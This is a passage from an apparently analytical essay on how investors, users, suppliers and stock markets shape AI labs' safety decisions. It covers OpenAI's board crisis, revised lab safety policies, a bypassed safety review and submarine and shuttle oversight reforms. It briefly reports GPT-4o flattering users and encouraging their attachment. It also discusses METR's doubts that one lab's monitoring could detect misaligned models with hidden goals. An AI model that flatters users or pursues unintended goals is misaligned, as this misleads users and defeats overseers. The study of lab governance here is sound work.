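Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered Altman a job and then assured OpenAI's employees they could have jobs too. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Even Sutskever signed it. Within five days the company had agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

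Employees also had a lot of money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares. The Harvard chapter reports that after the dismissal investors were pulling out of such deals and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. At those valuations, a $1 million holding had grown to about $2.8 million.

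Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to quit much more credible, because they could leave together and keep working on similar models with plenty of chips. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The board could still legally refuse to reinstate him, but it might then have been running a company with almost no staff.

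Another plausible reading is that the board failed mainly because it explained itself badly. It accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving examples, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors many of them didn't know. Some may have signed out of loyalty, fear for their colleagues' jobs or pressure from people around them. A board with clear evidence might have kept enough staff to survive.

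The case was also not simply a conflict between safety and profit. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a review by an outside law firm had found that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. One director who had voted to remove him described a broader aim, which was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

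The Harvard chapter's account of people's motives is, by its own admission, speculative, but its account of their power is much stronger. Whether the employees wanted money, justice for Altman or an explanation, they and Microsoft could together undo a decision that the board had the legal right to make. A better explanation might have changed what the employees wanted, but OpenAI would have been just as dependent on them.

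### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

ChatGPT's users also got OpenAI to reverse a decision in August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and the company restored it within a week.

GPT-4o flattered people more than GPT-5 did, so by bringing it back OpenAI returned some of the most attached users to the model that had encouraged their attachment. OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since suddenly removing a chatbot that people rely on can also hurt them. It had removed the old models mainly to make ChatGPT simpler, so restoring GPT-4o did not reverse anything it had announced as a safety measure.

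OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months after bringing it back, then withdrew it in February 2026, saying that only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day. The protest had delayed the model's retirement, and by February losing the remaining users would have hurt the company much less.

Anthropic depends more on businesses. PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that they provided 80% of its revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. It also estimated that total spending by existing customers would grow at least 40% a year. This makes Anthropic's income steadier than a chatbot company's, but gives managers a strong reason to concentrate on what those customers want next.

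Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that frontier labs have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. A lab that delays a release for more safety testing risks losing some of its customers.

### Suppliers who are also investors

In 2023 OpenAI relied heavily on one supplier, whereas Anthropic has spread its business among several. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that provide its computing power. None of them could easily shut Anthropic down alone, the way Altman feared Microsoft could shut down OpenAI.

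Some of these suppliers also have a large stake in Anthropic's success. Cape Fear Advisors traced the arrangements through other companies' financial filings in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon invested $8 billion through notes that are converting into non-voting shares. It also provides a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon's influence therefore does not come from shareholder votes, so a charter that limits those votes would do little to reduce it.

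The contracts can last much longer than a product. Anthropic has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a site in Kentucky. A separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. The State of AI, an industry website, reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX around $1.25 billion a month until 2029. If that is right, the SpaceX bill alone would be about $3.75 billion a quarter, or about 22% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

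Estimates of the total vary a lot. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* counted more than $180 billion of commitments in Anthropic's own announcements, while Forlini put the company's planned spending at up to $567 billion.

Fixed commitments to suppliers make it more expensive to delay a model. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a quarter and spends $7 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, which leaves a profit of $1 billion. It then holds back a new model for safety testing and loses a fifth of its revenue. If it rents chips by the hour and can cut its computing bill by a fifth, it still makes $400 million. If it has promised to pay for the chips whether it uses them or not, it loses $1 billion.

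Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, a thin margin of about 5%. The company warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable as more of its computing commitments came due.

These contracts can also help safety research, because a lab that has already paid for chips can use them for that research during a delay at almost no extra cost. OpenAI did this with many of its chips in the summer of 2026. The contracts are a problem mainly when the lab needs the revenue lost during the delay to pay for them. New capacity can also arrive late. Morningstar's analyst expected that Anthropic would then have to limit customers' use, turn new customers away or buy more expensive chips elsewhere. Safety researchers would then be competing with customers again for the chips the lab already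 had.

### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that shares sold at $83 first traded at $111.50. The company ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. By 28 November, Nolan reported, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

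Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for members of the public (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Hart and Zingales argue that small, scattered shareholders like these feel little responsibility because each has almost no influence. But the founders and a trust control most of the votes, which makes a hostile bid almost impossible. If amoral drift happens at Anthropic, the directors' fear of a takeover probably won't be the cause.

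The share price can still influence them in other ways. Employees own shares, and a holding worth $1 million at the end of the first day of trading would be worth about $570,000 if the company's value fell to $1 trillion. A low price also makes it more expensive to recruit staff by offering them shares or to raise money for chips. Mills reported before the flotation that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

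A lab's safety mission may also lower its share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. If so, directors could raise the share price by showing that they take the public purpose less seriously, without amending the charter.

On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Dario Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He compared recent advances to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and suggested driving at 90 while working out how to do so safely. Driving at 90 would be a real sacrifice for a company that could go 200, but it would still be 50% faster than before.

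### Higher costs and changed decisions

It is much easier to show that these ties discourage caution than that they changed a particular safety decision. The best evidence of a changed decision involves ChatGPT's users, who influenced both the release of the flattering update and the return of GPT-4o. In both cases, managers could see almost immediately what users wanted, while evidence of harm emerged more slowly and was harder to interpret.

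No comparable public evidence exists for long-term chip contracts or the stock market. Nobody has shown that Anthropic released a model early to pay a supplier, and the company has been public for only about two weeks. Outsiders would also struggle to detect such a decision, because managers can nearly always give another reason for a release date.

Labs have sometimes chosen caution despite the commercial drawbacks, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense, an unusually powerful customer, wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Axios still described the dispute as unresolved in June. The government was a small part of Anthropic's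 business, so we cannot infer from its refusal what the company would do if most of its customers wanted the same thing.

Some customers want more safety. Inter Capital, an investment firm promoting Anthropic's shares, says that banks, hospitals, law firms and defence customers check a supplier's governance before they buy, and that this has helped Anthropic. The claim is plausible because a bank must answer to its regulators for the software it uses, though the firm had an interest in making it. These customers give a safety team the powerful backing that Seagate's engineers lacked, but only for work on models the customers will use.

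Burgelman's Paris talk describes how a company put safety ahead of a very profitable product. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a popular painkiller, and several people in the Chicago area died. Johnson & Johnson told the public to stop taking it, halted production and withdrew every bottle, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Burgelman credits the company's stated values, which put patients before shareholders, and notes that sales soon recovered. But Johnson & Johnson was responding to deaths and an obvious danger, while a lab deciding whether to hold back its best-selling model may have only a worrying test result that its own researchers interpret differently.

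## How safety promises are rewritten or quietly bent

A lab that gets a worrying test result may have already publicly promised to wait. If its managers decide that waiting costs too much, they can revise the promise openly, and anyone can compare the new wording with the old. A promise can also fail through silent drift, when people gradually stop following it but its wording stays the same. Outsiders usually learn about this years later, from a lawsuit or an accident.

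### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels that became stricter as models became more capable. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as covering both development and deployment.

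Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's list leaves out the case in the last row of the table.

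| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
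| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The missing case may well be the most common one. If four competitors have such models, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards at each, it would find that evidence for all four only about 41% of the time. The new policy also reverses the effect of doubt. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required itself to make a case that a model was safely below a danger threshold. Now it needs good evidence about its competitors before any promise to delay applies.

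Anthropic must also now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's trust must approve the report. A separate "roadmap" sets safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The company lists three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May.

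Anthropic (2026) explained that danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The trial's results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

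Anthropic also blamed slow government action and said that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security for model files as "currently not possible". Anthropic cited competition more directly in comments to the press. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

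Impossible safeguards are an odd reason for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because it had promised to pause precisely when it could not protect a model. Anthropic has changed its view of what pausing would achieve. It now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen".

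Whether the argument is right depends on how competitors would respond. A pause by a leading lab might alarm governments and lead other labs to slow down, or those labs might take its customers. Nobody has tried it, so there is little evidence either way, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in concluding that other labs wouldn't slow down.

Mowshowitz reports, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". It did say from the start that it would update the policy, but people who relied on the promise to pause had reason to expect that promise to last until the company needed it. A company can always amend a voluntary promise, but the promise can still do some good by forcing the company to explain itself in public, as Anthropic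 did at length.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a provision to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The company set conditions for doing this. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's.

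The test of overall risk is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model has a 2% chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster. If OpenAI releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the chance rises only to 2.1%, because people who want to misuse such a model can already use the rival's. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase too small to matter. But if ten labs reasoned this way one after another, and each added the same amount, the chance would rise from 2% to 3%.

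The clause has some merit. Strict safeguards inconvenience honest customers, and they protect nobody if every attacker can easily use another company's model. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, which is better than making one quietly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same update, which made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory.

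### The mission without "safely"

OpenAI's mission statement is much less specific than a safety framework, but it is supposed to guide the whole organisation. American charities describe their missions in yearly tax filings, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the descriptions in OpenAI's filings.

In OpenAI's filings for 2022 and 2023, its mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, the mission became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

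Most of the attention went to the removal of "safely" from the mission. That exact word had been there for only two years, although every earlier version had mentioned building "safe" AI. The mission also lost its words about financial return, which had been there since the first filing, for 2016. That change is at least as relevant, because the company had just reorganised itself to attract investors.

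OpenAI said it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Its continued references to safety give this some support. Seven months before Altman signed the form, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opened with the shorter sentence, followed by a commitment to developing AI safely. Even OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its description of the year's activities.

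Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the change while reading the form. He argues, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, that it will now be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. Under the company's agreement with California's attorney general, the directors of its for-profit arm must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. So it matters whether the mission mentions safety, though a director could still argue that an unsafe AI would not benefit humanity.

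Ebrahim also sees the new wording as a sign that OpenAI puts profit ahead of safe products. The filing alone is weak evidence for that. The terms of OpenAI's late 2024 funding are better evidence of commercial pressure, since the $6.6 billion from investors would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Anthropic and OpenAI published their new wording, so critics could quote it back to them. In her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA kept its safety rules but came to accept what it had once treated as a warning. The book introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed it.

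*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened before the Challenger space shuttle accident. For years, engineers had found erosion after flights in the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and had recorded it openly. But each shuttle came back safely, so people at NASA increasingly treated the erosion as acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times.

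On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the boosters' seals would fail in the cold. Their superiors overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had once required people to show that a flight was safe, but by then the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe. They had good reasons to worry about the cold but no proof that the seals would fail.

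A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A spacecraft with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 flights safely about 38% of the time. Earlier flights are also weaker evidence if the next one flies in different conditions.

Vaughan found that NASA's experienced managers had sincerely thought the launch was safe and had followed their organisation's procedures. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Replacing them with more honest managers might therefore have changed very little.

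### From NASA to the labs

Barkett and colleagues apply this theory to AI labs, along with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They describe four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | Suggested parallel at AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Safety tests can delay a release and help a competitor |
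| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that returned safely with eroded seals | Staff treat a release without a disaster as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps warnings from decision-makers | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a launch |
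| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

The parallel is easiest to confirm for oversight. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and another company official make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers can criticise the assessment but cannot stop a release.

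The evidence on production pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues write that people arguing for caution at AI labs now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. But three of the four works they cite for this came out between 2014 and 2018, before any of the labs had a hit product. Those works could explain why a race might have this effect, but not show that it had. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which is a more direct sign. Shorter reviews could mean that the company had become less careful, or that it had automated some of the work.

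Past success may mislead an AI lab even more than it misled NASA. The shuttle was roughly the same machine from one flight to the next, but a lab releases a new model because it can do things the old one could not. A year of safe chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that an agent that can break into computers will be safe.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy. Nobody can measure a model's hidden goals as directly as engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring. AI labs also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Researchers usually get the full record of normalised deviance only after a disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly. We therefore can't learn from these accidents how often organisations drift in this way without a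 disaster, or how often they notice the drift and correct it.

They suggest a way to distinguish drift from learning as it happens. A company that is learning should change its policies in response to new information about safety, while the changes at a company that is drifting should follow competitive events and become more permissive. The next table applies this idea to some revisions that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

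| Change | Company's reason | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic allows six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones | Learning |
| March 2025: Anthropic adds a threshold for help with state weapons programmes | To make clear when a model needs stronger safeguards | Learning |
| April 2025: OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards | A rival might release a risky model without them | Competition |
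| May 2025: Anthropic's security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | The main danger is misuse by many users, and few employees could steal a model | Unclear, since Anthropic first applied the standard that month |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its unilateral pause | Unclear tests, competitors, weak government action and safeguards beyond one company | Learning and competition |

The changes that mention competitors are more recent than Anthropic's early technical changes and affect more important promises, which suggests drift. But this is a short list from two companies, sorted mainly by the reasons the companies gave, and a drifting company would probably describe its changes as learning.

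### GPT-4 in India

The best-documented case of a lab's safety rule being bypassed began before OpenAI was a consumer company. In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that models reaching certain levels of capability would be reviewed "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and that the companies had used this process for GPT-4.

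In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on real users in India through its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises the New Yorker's account of the test. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had.

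Microsoft's statement to the British government may have been literally true, if the safety board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release. But anyone who read the passage about the board would have thought the review came before any member of the public used the model.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described the incident under oath in May 2026. She was a witness for Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs a competing lab, xAI, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit later that month. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and gradually became "more like a product-focused organization". She left after the company closed her team.

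Campbell did not think the model in India had been very dangerous. Her concern was that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". This is close to Vaughan's point about the O-rings. If people skip a review and nothing goes wrong, they may find it easier to skip the next one. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

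Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that building AGI probably required a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI took a better approach to safety than xAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that she also accepted that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

She had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return in 2023. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury she had feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. These concessions weaken Musk's case against OpenAI more than they weaken her account of how the company changed, because OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still be less careful than it used to be.

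There may have been a second attempt to avoid the safety board. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Mira Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. McCauley gave similar testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Business Insider connects that model with India too, but other reports treat the two incidents separately.

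If Murati is right, Vaughan's theory does not explain that episode well. Vaughan described people who believed they were following an acceptable procedure, whereas Murati accused Altman of misleading a colleague about what the procedure was. The Indian test does not fit the theory well either, since one company reportedly ignored its partner's advice. Two incidents are also too few to show that skipping reviews had become normal at OpenAI.

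Microsoft ran the Indian test either before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 or within about a month of it, so ChatGPT's success is unlikely to have caused the breach. Microsoft's desire for a better search engine was reason enough to run the test.

### How much product success explains

A hit product makes a promise to pause more expensive to keep. Suppose a pause cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue for three months. At the start of 2025, when its run-rate revenue was $1 billion, the loss would have been about $50 million. In the quarter when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the loss would have been about $1.1 billion. That would have been the same share of a much larger company's revenue, but Anthropic's fixed commitments to suppliers had grown too.

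This gives Anthropic a motive but doesn't show that the company acted on it. A lab with no customers could have made the same decision because of competition, since it could also argue that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in front. However, competition and product success are hard to separate. ChatGPT and Claude Code showed competitors how much money they could make, which drew more investment into rival models. Anthropic's success therefore probably contributed to the race that the company now gives as a reason for not pausing alone.

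Government policy seems more independent of any particular product. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but it says that American policy moved towards economic growth and competitiveness instead. If this was an important reason for dropping its firm promise to pause, Anthropic should be willing to restore that promise once the law binds its competitors as well, which would be a useful test of its sincerity.

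New laws may also make companies more careful about what they promise. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI explains in a separate governance framework how its practices fit the rules in California and Europe. If a regulator might try to enforce the company's words, a lawyer would be more comfortable with a goal than with an unconditional promise.

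What Anthropic learned about safeguards explains many details of its revised policy. It found its filters for dangerous biological questions affordable and kept them, and it found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. But uncertain test results alone do not justify going ahead. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed an earlier threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. Its different conclusion about pausing depended on the argument about competitors.

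Product success probably mattered most indirectly, by giving labs more to lose by pausing and by strengthening the competition. No public record shows managers weakening a written safety promise and giving a product's revenue as the reason.

### Caution that cost money

In April 2026, about six weeks after giving up its unilateral pause, Anthropic restricted its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

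None of the four danger thresholds in the February policy was about hacking, so Anthropic's leaders were apparently willing to be cautious without one. The restriction also had benefits for the company, including goodwill from the organisations it helped and publicity for a very powerful model. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic must have given up some sales during the wait of about two months, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

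OpenAI's two-week training pause after the attack on Hugging Face is the other clear example. Most of the chips could do other work, so the main harm to the company was probably the delay. The pause followed an accident that had already embarrassed OpenAI, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before it went on general sale.

These decisions suggest that a successful lab can still be cautious. In both cases, though, the danger was hacking, which staff could demonstrate and customers could understand. A lab would find it harder to hold back a popular model only because researchers suspected it of having hidden goals.

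METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at how well Anthropic could detect that kind of danger. In October 2026 it published a review of the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training.

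METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A year without a catastrophe is therefore poor evidence about the next generation of models, which will have fewer of the limitations METR was relying on. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

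## Giving safety teams reserved budgets and the power to stop a release

METR could tell Anthropic that its risk report was inadequate but couldn't stop the company from releasing a model. At the labs, the people who can stop a release are often also responsible for research progress or sales. The US Navy began to separate similar responsibilities after it lost a submarine in 1963.

### Submarine safety after Thresher

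USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, a shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. It found 14% of them substandard, which suggests that more than 400 across the submarine may have been weak. At least one probably failed. Spray then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice seems to have blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

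Less than two months later, the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the crew can recover if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy lists every part that matters for this purpose and applies strict rules to each one.

Three separate offices share the authority. A programme manager runs the building or overhaul of a submarine and answers for its cost and schedule. A technical authority, made up of engineers formally responsible for particular subjects, sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety office audits the work. When the programme manager asks a senior official to certify a submarine for sea trials, representatives of the other two offices must be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the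 problem. Eccles (2014) calls this a "balanced separation of authorities". A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot relax a standard to catch up.

The Navy also requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as signed records of welds, materials and pressure tests. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however skilled the workers were. Under SUBSAFE, the people who want to take a submarine to sea have to prove that it is safe, whereas before the Challenger launch the burden of proof fell on the engineers who objected. Auditors check samples of the work on each submarine and visit shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters to see whether people there follow the rules.

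Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, counted no losses of certified submarines in the programme's first 50 years. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) to SUBSAFE. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the programme "wildly successful", but it overlooks Scorpion when it states that no American submarine has sunk since SUBSAFE began.

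The record is impressive, but the comparison probably exaggerates what SUBSAFE achieved. Submarines in 1915 were primitive, and their design would have improved anyway. The Navy also had no similar fleet outside the programme for comparison.

AI labs may learn more from the programme's own lapse than from its safety record. In 1984, when no certified submarine had ever sunk, the Navy ordered a thorough review. Auditors found faults, and a group of senior experts reported "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. In 1985 the Navy set up the independent safety office, an important part of the present design, to correct these problems. Staff now listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

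The accidents that Barkett and colleagues studied could not show whether organisations ever notice drift before a disaster. The Navy did notice it, because it checked for it. A 2025 MIT tutorial on managing safety makes such checks a general requirement, since any system of controls decays over time.

A lab would find some of this hard to copy. The Navy doesn't sell its submarines, so it loses no customers when one is late. An inspector can also test a weld, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a model's hidden goals. If a lab demanded proof as strict as the Navy's before every release, it might never release anything. It could still apply the rule to things it can already check, such as whether staff completed the required tests and switched on monitoring.

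### NASA after Columbia

NASA knew about SUBSAFE before it lost its second space shuttle, Columbia. NASA and the Navy began comparing their methods in August 2002. That December, NASA (2002) listed few exceptions and compliance checks by an organisation independent of programme managers among the Navy's strengths. Forty Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center the week Columbia launched from there in January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

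The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) concluded that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools for a better assessment. The investigators had expected safety staff to be closely involved at every level of shuttle management, but found that they were not. Safety staff got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

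The board recommended an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in an article by Warwick. In the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide "what is and is not an anomalous event". The power to define anomalies was important because NASA had grown used to damage that its own rules did not allow. Headquarters would pay for the authority directly, so that a shuttle manager could not cut its budget.

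The Columbia Accident Investigation Board allowed NASA to fly again before finishing this reform, but required a detailed plan before the next launch and yearly reports to Congress afterward. NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA (2004) described as already providing independent tests and reviews. SpaceRef reported that a group that checked NASA's progress judged that the agency had "met the intent" of the recommendations on management.

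By 2007 NASA's rules had already spread technical authority from the single body the board had described to engineering, safety and medical staff, many of them at its field centres. These staff were closer to the work, and their line of command remained separate from the programmes'.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and all of the crews came home. That record is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing another 22 safely without changing anything.

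### Keeping a separate team from being ignored

Mark Chen moved OpenAI's safety staff closer to its model developers on the grounds that a team outside the main work gets involved too late. People can also stop inviting such a team to meetings, or come to see it as an obstacle. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme and still had little influence, so closeness alone does not solve these problems.

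The Navy makes its safety staff hard to ignore by requiring everyone else to get a decision from them. Its technical experts rule on standards throughout a submarine's construction, so they learn about problems early. Designers and senior managers, including contractors' managers, also routinely go on the sea trials.

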